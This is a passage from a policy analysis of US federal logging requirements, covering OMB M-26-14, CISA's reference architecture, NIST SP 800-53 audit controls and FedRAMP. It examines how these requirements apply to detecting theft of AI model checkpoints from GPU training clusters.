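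For AI systems themselves, Barmettler reports that agencies should log user prompts, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), outputs, the decisions and actions of AI agents, and model lineage. The records need enough context for an analyst to tell normal behaviour from an attempt to manipulate the model or bypass its safeguards.

Nearly all of this concerns models in use, such as a chatbot or AI agent that an agency has deployed, and it would do little to protect a training cluster. Some training methods generate a huge number of prompts and outputs, but a log of them would not show who opened a checkpoint. Model lineage, the history of which data and earlier models went into a model, is the part most relevant to training. It could help an agency work out which version someone had stolen, but not who stole it.

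Barmettler, Edwards and Zorz mention no specific advice on supercomputers, schedulers or GPU networks, so a training cluster seems to fall under the LRA's general categories. *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) lists these as identity, endpoint, network, application, cloud, IoT and OT. A compute node is an endpoint, like any laptop, but a parallel file system has no obvious category. An agency with a training cluster has to adapt the general advice itself.

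### Deadlines and signs of progress

The LRA's publication started the clock for agencies:

| Deadline | Days after the LRA | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2026 | 90 | Submit an Agency Logging Plan to OMB and CISA |
| 18 December 2026 | 120 | Level 1 on all elements |
| 16 February 2027 | 180 | Level 2 on all elements |
| 6 July 2027 | 320 | Level 3 on all elements |

Edwards reports that CISA supplied a template for the plan. An agency must name who is responsible for logging, set priorities, make commitments on retention, access and protection, disclose its gaps, and explain how it will close them. According to Barmettler, CISA expects enough detail for a team to build the system from the plan without guessing at any major design decision.

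The deadlines will continue after July. CISA must review the LRA at least once a year, and after each published update, agencies have 30 days to revise their plans, 60 days to reach Level 2 and 120 days to reach Level 3. An update could in principle give GPU clusters their own guidance, and agencies would then have 120 days to comply with it.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public count of how many agencies submitted plans on time or how many will reach Level 1 by 18 December. Agencies have ten and a half months to get from the LRA to Level 3. M-21-31 allowed two years, and most agencies missed its schedule. But agencies have now had five years to build logging systems, and they have less data to keep.

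Evidence from neighbouring programmes is discouraging. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that more than 75% of civilian agencies missed a CISA deadline for securing their cloud services. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security blamed CISA's lack of power to compel them. OMB backs M-26-14 and has more leverage than CISA because it oversees agencies' budgets, but it also backed M-21-31.

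On the day the logging plans were due, GAO published an audit of a related effort, the move to zero trust, in which a network verifies every user and device instead of trusting whatever is already inside. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) found that 17 of 22 large civilian agencies had not fully addressed the guidance in their plans. Officials cited limited staff and money, much as they had when GAO asked about logging in 2023. GAO told the departments of Agriculture, Commerce and Homeland Security to document the zero trust maturity of their high-value assets and high-impact systems. M-26-14 puts these systems first, so it is worrying that the three departments had not finished grading them under an older scheme from CISA, which is part of Homeland Security.

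This suggests that some of the plans will lack detail, and a hurried plan would probably leave out an unusual system such as a training cluster. It doesn't show that agencies will miss the logging deadlines.

### The dispute over the memorandum

OMB justified the mandate partly on cost and partly on speed. Vought wrote that agencies had been keeping data of little use, and that attackers were using automation and AI to break in and move between systems faster, so agencies had to detect and respond to them faster. Money spent storing old logs leaves less for the tools and analysts that do this.

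In GovCIO Media & Research's *OMB Shifts Federal Cyber Logging Rules to Risk-Based Security*, Hemant Baidwan, a former acting chief information security officer at the Department of Homeland Security, called the memorandum "a practical reset" and said that agencies' security chiefs had wanted it for some time. Chris Henderson, the security chief of Huntress Labs, complained in the same article that the old mandate, M-21-31, specified activities to log without regard to how critical the system was. That is a little unfair, because M-21-31 told agencies to begin with their most important systems, although it eventually required the same logs from all of them.

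Henderson also worried that agencies may struggle to pay for the new approach's tools in time, because federal budgets move slowly. He further worried that agencies would neglect vulnerable systems they ranked as low risk. This second concern is serious because intruders often enter through an unimportant machine and work their way to an important one. M-26-14 partly addresses this by applying the baseline to every system and using risk only to decide what agencies do first and what they do beyond the minimum.

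Nick Leiserson, who worked on cyber policy in the Biden White House and is now at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that OMB rescinded M-21-31 at once but gave CISA 90 days to write the new guidance. In CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*, he said this gave agencies a reason not to budget for logging for six months or more, and that he saw no reason not to issue both documents together. CISA finished on time, but there were still 210 days between the end of the old mandate and the first deadline for agencies to reach any level of the new one. It is unknown whether agencies did less logging in the meantime.

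In October 2025 Bill Wright, then head of government affairs at Elastic, proposed that agencies continuously stream every type of log to a central location. According to FedScoop's *OMB swaps Biden-era cyber memo for new prioritized logging tactic*, Wright argued that this would close the gaps left by intermittent collection and give investigators an unbroken chain of evidence. Seven months later OMB did nearly the reverse, and Harmon, of the same company, praised the result. Much of the public comment on M-26-14 has come from suppliers, who can sell products under either policy, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that it will work.

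Wright's proposal would be very expensive on a training cluster, so operators are clearly right to choose among logs there. But they get no credit for choosing well under M-26-14's main measure of coverage.

### Scoring the example cluster

Take the cluster with 8,000 GPUs, and assume for now that its inventory is complete and lists only hardware. Its score for collection coverage depends on which machines the operator logs:

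| Machines that supply the required logs | Number | Coverage | Level on this element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login, management and storage servers | 100 | 8.3% | 0 |
| The same servers and all switches | 200 | 16.7% | 0 |
| Compute nodes | 1,000 | 83.3% | 2 |
| Compute nodes and switches | 1,100 | 91.7% | 3 |
| Compute nodes, switches and storage servers | 1,170 | 97.5% | 4 |

An operator can reach Level 3 by logging only the compute nodes and switches, with no logs from the login servers, the management servers that control the cluster or the servers that hold the checkpoints. An operator who logs only those 100 servers is at Level 0, which the memorandum labels "ineffective", despite being much better placed to investigate a stolen checkpoint. An operator could even reach Level 4 with no logs from the login and management servers, and without those logs it could not easily connect an account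 to a theft.

Compute nodes need logs because an intruder who controls one may be able to reach the checkpoints. But logging the thousandth compute node adds as much to the score as logging the server that runs the scheduler, even though the node's logs are far less useful in an investigation.

This can happen without anyone trying to manipulate the score. Compute nodes are usually identical, so an administrator can often turn on logging for all of them with one change to a shared configuration. Storage servers may come from a specialist supplier and need separate work. A team with a deadline in two weeks would naturally start with the thousand compute nodes, and that alone would bring it to Level 2 on coverage.

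#### The effect of an incomplete inventory

Collection coverage is a share of the machines in the inventory, not of the machines that exist. An agency can reach Level 3 with an inventory that lists 90% of its machines and logs from 90% of those, and 90% of 90% is 81%. The same multiplication gives the minimum for each level:

| Level on both elements | Inventory × coverage | Share of real machines with logs | Machines without logs, out of 1,200 |
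|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% × 50% | 35% | 780 |
| 2 | 80% × 80% | 64% | 432 |
| 3 | 90% × 90% | 81% | 228 |
| 4 | 95% × 95% | 90.25% | 117 |

At every level, even Level 4, the operator may leave more than 100 machines unlogged, so these could include all the login, management and storage servers.

An operator can also raise the cluster's score by leaving machines off the inventory. If the operator has a complete inventory of 1,200 machines but logs only the 1,000 compute nodes, coverage is 83.3%, which is Level 2. If the operator then drops the 100 login, management and storage servers from the inventory, the inventory still lists 1,100 of the 1,200 machines, or 91.7%, which is enough for Level 3. Coverage rises to 1,000 out of 1,100, or 90.9%, which is also Level 3. The cluster moves up a level on coverage even though the operator has collected no new logs and has lost track of its most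 sensitive servers.

This would be hard to do by accident on a real cluster, because purchase records and the scheduler's node list make most machines easy to count. Smaller items, such as a supplier's maintenance server, are easier to miss.

#### Do other parts of the memorandum prevent this?

An agency can set different requirements for different machines. The maturity model counts a machine as covered when the agency has the logs "required by the Agency Logging Plan" for it, so a plan could require detailed records of file access from storage servers and only logins and privileged commands from compute nodes. This would produce better logs at a lower cost, but each storage server would still count as only one of 1,200 machines in the score. It is unclear whether OMB would count compute nodes as covered if the plan required no logs from them. If it did, the cluster would score 83.3% without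 collecting any logs.

Software counts as well as hardware, so the scheduler and the file system software could be separate assets. How much this helps depends on how the agency counts software. If its inventory lists 50 software products once each, for a total of 1,250 assets, Level 3 requires logs from 1,125. An operator that logs all the compute nodes and switches would then also need logs from 25 of the products, and Linux and the other programs on the compute nodes might supply most of those. If the inventory instead lists every copy of every program, the compute nodes dominate the count about as much as before, because they hold most of the copies.

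Where the agency draws the system boundary matters more. If it treated the login, management and storage servers as one system and the compute nodes and switches as another, each would get its own score. An operator with no logs from the 100 servers would have one system at Level 0, and would have to log 90 of them to reach Level 3. M-26-14 does not tell agencies to divide a cluster this way. Doing so would probably add paperwork, and it would make the agency's overall figures look worse, which may put some agencies off.

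The maturity model is only part of the memorandum. The baseline also requires logs that show who performed an operation, which data they accessed and how much data an incident affected. An operator with no logs from the login or storage servers would almost certainly fail to meet that baseline, whatever its coverage score. The cluster would also be an early priority if its weights made it a high-impact system. CISA also expects agencies to test whether their logs are usable, and the first rehearsal of a checkpoint theft should expose a gap this large.

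M-26-14 therefore requires an agency to log its checkpoint storage, but OMB will judge progress from percentages that look the same whether or not the agency does. A cluster also counts as one system in those percentages, the same as a small payroll database.

OMB could fix most of this by extending an existing rule. The lowest of the five elements already sets a system's level, and the lowest-scoring zone could likewise set a cluster's coverage. An operator who logs every compute node but no storage servers would then be at Level 0. An agency can write the same test into its own logging plan without waiting for OMB.

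## The audit controls of NIST SP 800-53

M-26-14 specifies what an agency's defenders must be able to find out, but not what each server must record. For that, agencies use the AU family of controls in SP 800-53. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, as the catalogue is titled, states each control in general terms and leaves blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as which events to log or how often to review the logs. NIST calls these blanks organisation-defined parameters.

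Many controls have enhancements, numbered in brackets, which add to the basic requirement. AU-9, for example, requires an organisation to protect its logs, and AU-9(2) requires it to store them on a different machine from the one they describe. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* page, which reproduces the catalogue, lists 56 controls and enhancements in the family. The moderate baseline includes 16 of them, which contain 26 blanks.

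SP 800-53B, the companion volume on baselines, explains that once an organisation fills in a blank in a control, the value becomes a permanent part of that control. The organisation records the value in the system's security plan, and an assessor checks the system against it. Because organisations can choose different values, two clusters can pass the same control with very different logs.

Assessors use another companion volume, SP 800-53A. According to NIST, the volume's procedures verify that controls are in place, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired security outcomes. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* lists the methods as examine, interview and test. For logging, assessors would read the plan and the settings, ask staff what they do with the logs, and trigger an event to see whether a record appears.

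NIST (2025) issued the current release of the catalogue, 5.2.0, in August 2025 to improve the security of software updates and patches. The release left the requirements of the AU family essentially unchanged but added an item called Logging Syntax under SA-15, a control on how developers build software. ExecutiveGov describes Logging Syntax as an electronic format for recording security events. A common format would help on a cluster, where the scheduler, file system and operating system usually write their logs differently.

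### Choosing the events: AU-2

The other AU controls depend on AU-2, which requires the organisation to list the types of event the system can log, then choose which ones to log and when. The organisation must also consult other teams that need the logs, explain why its selection is adequate for investigating an incident afterwards, and review the selection at an interval it sets.

NIST's suggested events to log include password changes, failed logins, failed attempts at access and the use of administrator privileges, but not successful file reads. NIST gives the example of an organisation that needs a system to be able to log every file access, but may turn that logging on only in specific circumstances because of the burden on performance. An operator with a thousand compute nodes reading from one file system would welcome this option, but turning off file access logging would remove the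 log that shows who opened a checkpoint.

NIST limits the choice of which events to log by telling organisations to include any that laws, directives or policies require. M-26-14 requires agencies to be able to identify data that someone accessed, so an agency has to log at least some file reads. A private developer that adopts SP 800-53 voluntarily has no such obligation.

An assessor can easily compare the list of events with the machines' settings and check that the reviews took place, but judging the explanation is harder. A strict assessor would ask how the operator could investigate a stolen checkpoint without records of file reads, while a lenient one might accept any explanation in the plan.

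### Producing the records: AU-3 and AU-12

AU-3 is one of the few controls with no blanks for the organization to fill in. Every audit record must establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people, programs or objects involved. An assessor would pull sample records from each kind of machine and check them for all six elements.

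The moderate baseline adds AU-3(1), which requires audit records to include any further details the organisation specifies. NIST suggests identifying the individual behind a group account. A cluster operator might add the job number and the amount of data read. NIST also advises leaving out unnecessary details, which can mislead analysts or make relevant information harder to find.

AU-12 requires the system to produce the records that the organisation chose under AU-2. It leaves open which components must be able to produce them and who may select the events for each component. FedRAMP specifies the components for cloud providers, and other organisations choose their own. This choice matters as much as the choice of events, because an operator could choose to log every opening of a checkpoint file and still get no records if the storage servers, or the machines that open files on them, are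 not on the list of components.

NIST notes that organisations typically apply audit controls to components that can log, and not necessarily to every user-level component. An operator might use this to exempt a storage appliance with poor logging. An assessor can check most directly by opening a test file on the checkpoint file system and asking to see the record.

### Clocks, capacity and failures: AU-8, AU-4 and AU-5

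AU-8 covers time stamps. The organisation decides how precise they must be, and each one must use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) or show its offset from UTC. NIST allows different precision for different components, which suits a cluster. One-second precision is enough to connect a login to a copy that takes several minutes, but not to work out which of a thousand nodes acted first. Precision is of little use if the clocks disagree, as with the login machine that runs five minutes fast. A separate control, SC-45, covers clock synchronisation. An assessor would look at the time settings and compare the clocks on a few machines.

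AU-4 requires enough storage to hold audit logs for the retention period the organisation sets. Without compression, a cluster that writes 5 terabytes of logs a day needs about 1.8 petabytes to keep them for a year. With only 500 terabytes, it would run out of space in 100 days.

AU-5 covers what happens when that store is full or logging otherwise stops. The organisation decides whom to alert, how quickly, and what else the system should do, if anything. NIST's examples are overwriting the oldest records, stopping the production of new ones, and shutting the system down. Few operators would stop 8,000 GPUs because a log disk is full, so most would probably overwrite old records. But an intruder could then generate enough junk entries to overwrite the records of the intrusion. An assessor might stop the logging service on a test machine and see who receives an alert, and when.

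### Protecting the records: AU-9

AU-9 requires an organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and to alert people it has chosen if it detects any of these. The moderate baseline adds AU-9(4), which lets only a subset of administrators, named by the organisation, manage logging. NIST reasons that administrators whose own actions are logged may turn logging off or alter the records. An assessor would look up who has permission to change the logs, then try to change them from an account that should not have that permission.

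No AU control in the moderate baseline explicitly requires an organisation to copy logs off the machine that produced them. AU-4(1) and AU-9(2) do, but AU-4(1) is in no baseline and AU-9(2) is only in the high one. M-26-14 doesn't clearly require agencies to copy logs either, since it lets analysts query them where they already are. An assessor could still object under AU-9 that a server's own administrator can delete its logs. The operator could answer that deletion by an administrator is not "unauthorised", a weak defence that might still succeed.

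### Reading and keeping them: AU-6, AU-7 and AU-11

AU-6 requires the organisation to review its audit records. The organisation decides how often to review them, what activity counts as inappropriate or unusual, and who receives the findings. At the moderate baseline, it must also use automated tools and correlate records from different stores, for example to match a login in one log with a file read in another. This control addresses the failure in CISA's red-team exercise, where nobody noticed the evidence in the logs. An assessor would ask for past findings and the team's response to them, because a schedule of reviews does not prove that anyone carried them out.

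AU-7, which first appears in the moderate baseline, requires tools that summarise records without changing the originals or their order. AU-7(1) adds the ability to search by fields that the organisation selects. One way to test this is to give an analyst a file name and ask for every account that opened the file last month.

AU-11 lets each organisation set its own retention period, consistent with its records policy. Agencies must keep logs for at least 12 months under M-26-14, but a private operator without contractual duties could choose 30 days. An assessor can check compliance by asking the operator to produce a record that is almost old enough to delete.

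### What the high baseline adds

Each baseline includes everything in the one below it:

| Control | Low | Moderate adds | High adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU-1 Policy and procedures | Yes | | |
| AU-2 Event logging | Yes | | |
| AU-3 Record content | Yes | (1) Extra details | |
| AU-12 Record generation | Yes | | (1) System-wide trail in time order; (3) Quick changes to logging |
| AU-8 Time stamps | Yes | | |
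| AU-4 Storage capacity | Yes | | |
| AU-5 Response to logging failure | Yes | | (1) Warning before storage is full; (2) Real-time alerts |
| AU-9 Protection | Yes | (4) Fewer administrators with access | (2) Separate storage; (3) Cryptographic protection |
| AU-6 Review and analysis | Yes | (1) Automation; (3) Correlation across stores | (5) Integration with other data; (6) Correlation with physical access |
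| AU-7 Summaries and reports | No | AU-7 itself; (1) Searching | |
| AU-11 Retention | Yes | | |
| AU-10 Non-repudiation | No | | AU-10 itself |
| Total AU entries | 10 | 16 | 25 |

The most valuable additions for a cluster are AU-9(2) and AU-9(3). AU-9(2) keeps copies of audit records on a separate system, so an intruder who controls a storage server cannot erase its history by deleting local files. Under AU-9(3), signed hashes would reveal changes to those copies. AU-12(1) combines records from different machines into one trail, with timestamps that agree to within a tolerance the organisation sets, which makes it much easier to trace someone's activity from a login node to the checkpoint store.

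AU-12(3) requires that authorised staff be able to change what the system logs within a set time. This makes NIST's advice on file access more reasonable, because an operator could turn on file logging within minutes of a warning. But the logs would not show any reads from before the change, and a single read may be enough to steal a file.

The real-time alerts in AU-5(2) must arrive within seconds. Under AU-6(5), an organization combines audit records with at least one other source, such as vulnerability scans or performance data. Under AU-6(6), it combines them with records of who entered the building. For example, if an administrator's account is in use at a console in the data centre but the door log shows that its owner never came in, the mismatch would warrant investigation.

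Non-repudiation, in AU-10, is the most demanding addition. The organisation must have "irrefutable evidence" that an individual performed certain actions, which the organisation chooses. An ordinary log entry is weaker evidence because it shows only which account acted, and someone else may have stolen the password. NIST mentions digital signatures as one technique. An operator could require an administrator to sign every checkpoint export with a personal key, and an assessor could then verify a few signatures. This would provide good evidence about approved exports, but a thief who bypassed the approval step would leave no signature.

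The remaining 31 entries are in none of the three baselines, so an organisation has to add them itself. Some are well suited to protecting model weights. AU-6(8) has analysts use a separate system to examine the full text of administrators' commands. AU-9(5) requires two people to approve the deletion or movement of logs, much like Level 4 of M-26-14. AU-13 has an organisation monitor public websites for its own information, which might reveal weights that someone had posted on a code-sharing platform.

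### Privileged functions and system monitoring

Two controls outside the AU family also affect what a cluster records and whether anyone responds to it. The simpler one, AC-6(9), reads in full: "Log the execution of privileged functions." It has no blanks for the operator to fill in and applies at the moderate and high baselines, so an operator cannot avoid it by choosing other events under AU-2. An assessor could test it by running an administrator's command and looking for the record.

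What counts as a privileged function is still somewhat unclear. NIST mentions disabling, circumventing or altering security controls, creating accounts, checking system integrity and managing cryptographic keys. Using administrator rights to read a file that permissions would otherwise protect seems to qualify, because it circumvents a control, but reading a file that one's ordinary account may open does not. On a cluster where every researcher on a project can read its checkpoints, AC-6(9) would therefore not cover most of the people who could take one.

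SI-4, system monitoring, requires an organisation to watch for attacks, unauthorised connections and unauthorised use. It covers detecting events as they happen, while the AU family covers producing and keeping the records. The organisation specifies its monitoring objectives and methods, and who receives the results. An assessor would want to see where the monitoring tools are, what they look for, and what happened after recent alerts.

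Several of its enhancements could catch a checkpoint leaving a cluster:

- **SI-4(2)** requires automated tools that analyse events in near real time. It is part of the moderate baseline.
- **SI-4(4)** covers traffic in and out of the system, including the unauthorised export of information.
- **SI-4(11)** looks for anomalies in outbound traffic. NIST's examples include large file transfers and long-lasting connections.
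- **SI-4(18)** looks for covert export, such as data hidden inside other files.
- **SI-4(20)** adds extra monitoring of administrators.

NIST acknowledges that monitoring devices can slow a network and suggests placing them at selected points on the perimeter and near key servers. On a cluster, the natural places are the data transfer nodes and the checkpoint store. Large transfers are routine there, so a rule based on size alone would raise many false alarms. To address this, SI-4(13) has the organisation build profiles of normal traffic and tune its monitoring tools to them.

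### An administrator copies a checkpoint

Suppose an administrator logs in to a management server at night and uses administrator rights to copy a 1.4-terabyte checkpoint from the parallel file system to an outside computer. Linux would typically record this as a command and a series of file opens, one for each piece of the checkpoint. The table combines these into one record. If a field in any of the first six rows is missing, the record fails AU-3 and also AU-12, which requires records with AU-3's content. The last column gives the other control that the gap affects.

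| Field | Entry for this copy | Other control affected if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event (AU-3) | Checkpoint file opened by a copy command with administrator rights | AU-7(1): analysts cannot search for this type of event |
| When (AU-3) | 14 November 2026, 02:14:07 UTC | AU-8: the record has no valid time stamp |
| Where (AU-3) | Management server 3, reading from the checkpoint file system | AU-6(3): analysts cannot match it with the storage servers' records |
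| Source (AU-3) | Process 48213, started from a remote login at a recorded address | AU-6(3): analysts cannot match it with the login |
| Outcome (AU-3) | Success | AU-6: reviewers cannot judge the impact |
| Identity (AU-3) | Account admin07; file step-90000 | AU-10 at the high baseline, if the operator applied it to copying |
| Extra details (AU-3(1)) | 1.4 terabytes read; address of the outside computer | None, unless the operator chose to record these details |

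If several administrators share one account, "root" in the identity field may satisfy AU-3 without showing which of them made the copy. The operator could have prevented this by specifying the individual user's identity as an extra detail to record under AU-3(1).

If there is no record at all, AU-12 fails if the operator had chosen to log such reads on that server and passes otherwise. AC-6(9) should still produce a record of the command, because this administrator used special rights. A researcher who copied the same file from an ordinary account could leave only a record of the login.

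The copy would take about 19 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection and finish at around 02:33. An analyst who reviewed the logs at nine every morning would satisfy a daily review under AU-6 but find the theft about six and a half hours after the copy finished. To stop the copy in progress, the operator needs an alert under SI-4 and someone on duty to respond.

The administrator might then try to delete the evidence. At the moderate baseline, AU-9(4) should deny this person access to the logging tools, and AC-5, on separation of duties, requires the organisation to separate the jobs that it considers risky to combine. But an administrator with full rights on a Linux server can normally delete its local logs. The high baseline requires a copy of the logs on another system, which is a much better safeguard if the administrator has no rights there.

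A more basic problem with relying on a baseline here is that SP 800-53B lists threats its baselines do not address. These include insiders and advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as state hacking groups, which are probably the two most worrying kinds of thief for valuable model weights. NIST expects organisations that face them to need additional controls. Even a cluster that meets the entire high baseline has therefore met a standard that does not account for insiders like this administrator.

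### The freedom to choose

The blanks are the best feature of these controls. Unlike the fixed list in M-21-31, AU-2 works for any system, and an operator can write a rule for checkpoints into it today without waiting for a new memorandum. The same freedom lets an operator pass while recording little about the weights. Both sets of values below are for a private cluster at the moderate baseline:

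| Blank | A value that could pass and reveal little | A value that would help in a theft |
|---|---|---|
| AU-2: events | Logins, failed access and administrators' commands; file reads only during an investigation | The same, plus every opening of a checkpoint file by anything except the training job |
| AU-3(1): extra details | Session number | Person, job number, amount read and destination |
| AU-12: components | Login and management servers | The same, plus every machine that can open checkpoints |
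| AU-5: action when storage is full | Overwrite the oldest records | Overwrite other records before those on checkpoints |
| AU-6: review | Monthly, for repeated failed logins | Daily, for unusual reads of checkpoints |
| AU-11: retention | 30 days | At least 12 months |

Each value on the left has a plausible justification in cost or performance, and NIST's own discussion supports the one for file reads. An operator that used these values could honestly pass an expensive assessment and still be unable to tell afterwards whether anyone had copied the weights.

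NIST lets organisations tailor a baseline, but they may not remove controls arbitrarily, and a responsible official has to approve the reasons. An agency may not remove a control that a law or policy requires. These limits mainly concern removing controls, and an organisation that fills in a blank with a weak value has still kept the control. The main protection against weak values is AU-2's requirement to explain why the events chosen for logging are adequate for an investigation. How well it works depends on the assessor and the official who approves the plan.

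SP 800-53B offers a starting point for a better test. NIST observes that assessors have traditionally passed or failed controls one at a time, and suggests grouping them by the capability they are meant to provide together. For a cluster, that capability could be finding out within a day who opened a given checkpoint and where the copy went. The values on the left would clearly fail a test of that capability.

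### NIST's help with filling in the blanks

For more detail, AU-2 refers readers to SP 800-92, Kent and Souppaya's 2006 guide to log management. The unfinished revision by Scarfone and Souppaya is unlikely to specify which file system events an operator should record, because NIST intends it to cover only planning, not the implementation of logging technology or the use of log data.

An overlay can recommend values for the blanks in AU-2. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, an announcement from August 2025, defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and guidance that adapt a baseline. NIST has an overlay for high-performance computing and is planning several for AI.

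NIST's AI overlay project covers five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for AI developers. In October 2026, NIST renamed the project after an executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project page, now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists model weights among the components the overlays will address.

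So far the most detailed text is an outline of the predictive AI overlay, which NIST (2026) released for a workshop in January. It concerns models that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants, so large training clusters are not its main subject. NIST proposes to include AU-2, AU-6 and SI-4 but has not yet written advice for them. It has drafted text for SI-4(2), under which monitoring tools would track interactions with all the data sets and algorithms used in training. Read literally, that text covers a huge amount of activity on a cluster, and it does not mention checkpoints.

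The draft advice on AC-6 is more useful. NIST suggests giving each training pipeline an identity that no one else shares and restricting it to specific data, model files and computing resources. This would make the checkpoint rule in the table above much safer, because exempting the training job from logging is risky if twenty people can use its account.

The advice in SC-7(10) on preventing data from leaving the system fits large models badly. NIST applies it to deployment and maintenance but not to training, because it assumes that a leak during training may do less harm and that ordinary IT methods may prevent it. This may be true of a model that predicts when a pump will fail, but a checkpoint from the last week of training a large general-purpose model could be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished weights.

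The outline also assumes a moderate-impact system that already implements the moderate baseline, although NIST says it will revisit this. A cluster whose weights would cause severe harm in the wrong hands should be high-impact. If NIST keeps the assumption, the operator of such a cluster would have to add the high baseline's separate log storage and cryptographic protection to the overlay.

The overlay for AI developers is likely to be the most relevant to training. NIST (2025) says that, if resources allow, it may map SP 800-53 to its existing guidance on secure AI development and on managing the misuse of powerful models. NIST plans to release the developer overlay after those for predictive and generative AI. It first aimed to publish a draft of one overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it moved the target to between April and June 2026 and planned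 to finalize the whole series in 2027. As of 20 October 2026, the project page listed no draft later than the January outline.

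## FedRAMP and contract rules for commercial GPU clouds

FedRAMP used to set most of the values that NIST leaves open in the AU family for cloud services. In June 2026, it announced that it was removing nearly all of its values. A GPU cloud that sells to federal agencies will soon choose most of its own logging settings, much as a private operator already does.

### How a cloud service gets certified

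OMB's *FedRAMP Policy Memo* explains that Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in 2022. A provider goes through one security assessment, and many agencies can reuse the results. Each agency must still decide whether to accept the risk of using the service, a decision called an authorisation to operate.

According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, many people mistakenly believed that a "FedRAMP authorization" accepted the risk on behalf of the whole government, so FedRAMP now calls its own approval a certification. It has also replaced the low, moderate and high levels for cloud services with Classes B, C and D. A new entry level, Class A, is for providers that have recently passed another audit, such as the commercial SOC 2 Type II.

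The new classes' logging requirements stay close to NIST's baselines. Class C has the same 16 AU entries as the moderate baseline. Class D has 27, two more than the high baseline. The additions are AU-6(4), which covers reviewing logs from many components in one place, and AU-6(7), which covers what each user or program may do with those logs.

Under the certification rules FedRAMP (2026) published in June, a provider first lists its service on FedRAMP's marketplace. For Classes B to D, it then needs an assessment from the previous three months by a recognised independent assessor. The provider must also have checked its own package of documents within the previous seven days.

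Providers can choose between two types of FedRAMP certification. The older type, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53. To get it, providers have usually needed an agency to sponsor them and sign its own authorisation first. Schellman, a FedRAMP assessment firm, calls the need for a sponsor one of the biggest barriers to entering the market. The newer type, FedRAMP 20x, requires no sponsor because FedRAMP certifies the service directly.

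### The values FedRAMP filled in

Most of the old values below come from FedRAMP's *NIST 800-53 Security Controls Catalog Revision 5*, a spreadsheet of the former high baseline. The current values come from FedRAMP's page on the AU control family.

| Blank | Old value | Old level | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU-2: events the system can log | Logins, account management, object access, policy changes, privileged functions, process tracking, system events | Moderate and high | Provider decides |
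| AU-3(1): extra details | Include bytes sent and received, the person behind a group account, full text of privileged commands | Moderate and high | Provider decides |
| AU-5: response to a logging failure | "Overwrite oldest record" | Moderate and high | Provider decides |
| AU-6: review of logs | "At least weekly" | Moderate and high | Provider decides, under FedRAMP's vulnerability rules |
| AU-8: precision of time stamps | One second | Moderate and high | Provider decides |
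| AU-11: retention | At least 90 days online, then offline under National Archives rules | Moderate and high | Provider decides |
| AU-12: components that must produce records | All "where audit capability is deployed/available" | Moderate and high | The same |
| AU-5(1): warning that storage is filling up | At 75% full, or a month before expected trouble | High | Provider decides |
| AU-9(2): copying logs to a separate system | At least weekly | High | Provider decides |
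| AU-10: actions that need irrefutable evidence | Adding, changing, deleting, approving, sending or receiving data | High | The same |

*AU-2 Event Logging (L)(M)(H)*, a copy of the old text from the software company Cloudaware, labels the event list as applying to the low, moderate and high levels. Cloudaware's *AU-5 Response to Audit Logging Process Failures (L)(M)(H)* has the same instruction for the moderate level, to overwrite old records.

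Under the old event list, a provider did not have to log reads of model weights continually. The list specified only what the system had to be able to log, which included "object access" such as opening a checkpoint file. In a later part of AU-2, FedRAMP let the provider choose which of those events to log continually.

FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026), which announced the change, argues that a required minimum also becomes a maximum. Hardly any providers tried to exceed the assigned values, even when their commercial service already did better. Many of the values also came from standards that the defence and homeland security departments had agreed on before they used commercial clouds.

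Some of the old values support this argument. A provider could meet the high baseline by copying its logs to a separate system once a week, so an administrator who copied a checkpoint could have had days to delete the local records. Commercial providers commonly forward logs within minutes. FedRAMP also prescribed overwriting the oldest records, which was worse because an intruder could then erase the evidence by filling the log with junk entries.

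The requirements for weekly log review and 90 days of online log storage are harder to give up. Neither would stop a theft, but an agency could count on both without reading a provider's documents. Providers now choose their own values and must record them, and FedRAMP and the agencies review them. FedRAMP hopes providers will compete on quality. That could work for a large customer with its own security engineers, but a small agency renting a few hundred GPUs may never compare two providers' log settings.

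The public also had little opportunity to comment on the logging values. In its earlier proposal on the AU family, one of several released in April, FedRAMP said it would make no changes to those controls.

The value for AU-12 covers every compute node on a GPU cluster, since Linux can produce audit records, but not a switch or storage appliance that lacks that capability. The value for AU-10 is more demanding. Copying a checkpoint to an outside computer counts as sending data, so a Class D provider needs evidence of who copied it that the person could not plausibly deny. Few clusters could produce such evidence for an ordinary file copy.

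FedRAMP has widened vulnerability detection beyond monthly scans to cover all potential weaknesses, and it now includes reviewing logs under AU-6. *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives 7 December 2026 as the deadline for providers to adopt those rules.

### What is left of M-21-31

FedRAMP (2023) decided, after consulting OMB, that M-21-31 did not apply directly to commercial cloud services, but that providers had to help their agency customers comply. FedRAMP wrote this duty into AU-11, on retention, and AC-4(4) and SI-4(10), on encrypted traffic.

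Copies of the old AU-11 differ. myctrl.tools' *AU-11 Audit Record Retention* requires the provider either to let agencies export their logs or to store the logs for them in line with M-21-31. Under that version, the requirement should be "automatically updated" if OMB rescinds or replaces the memorandum. Cloudaware's *AU-11 Audit Record Retention (L)(M)(H)* has no such clause and sets the retention period as "a time period in compliance with M-21-31". A provider using the first version would now follow M-26-14, while one using the second would have a retention period tied to a memorandum that is no longer in force.

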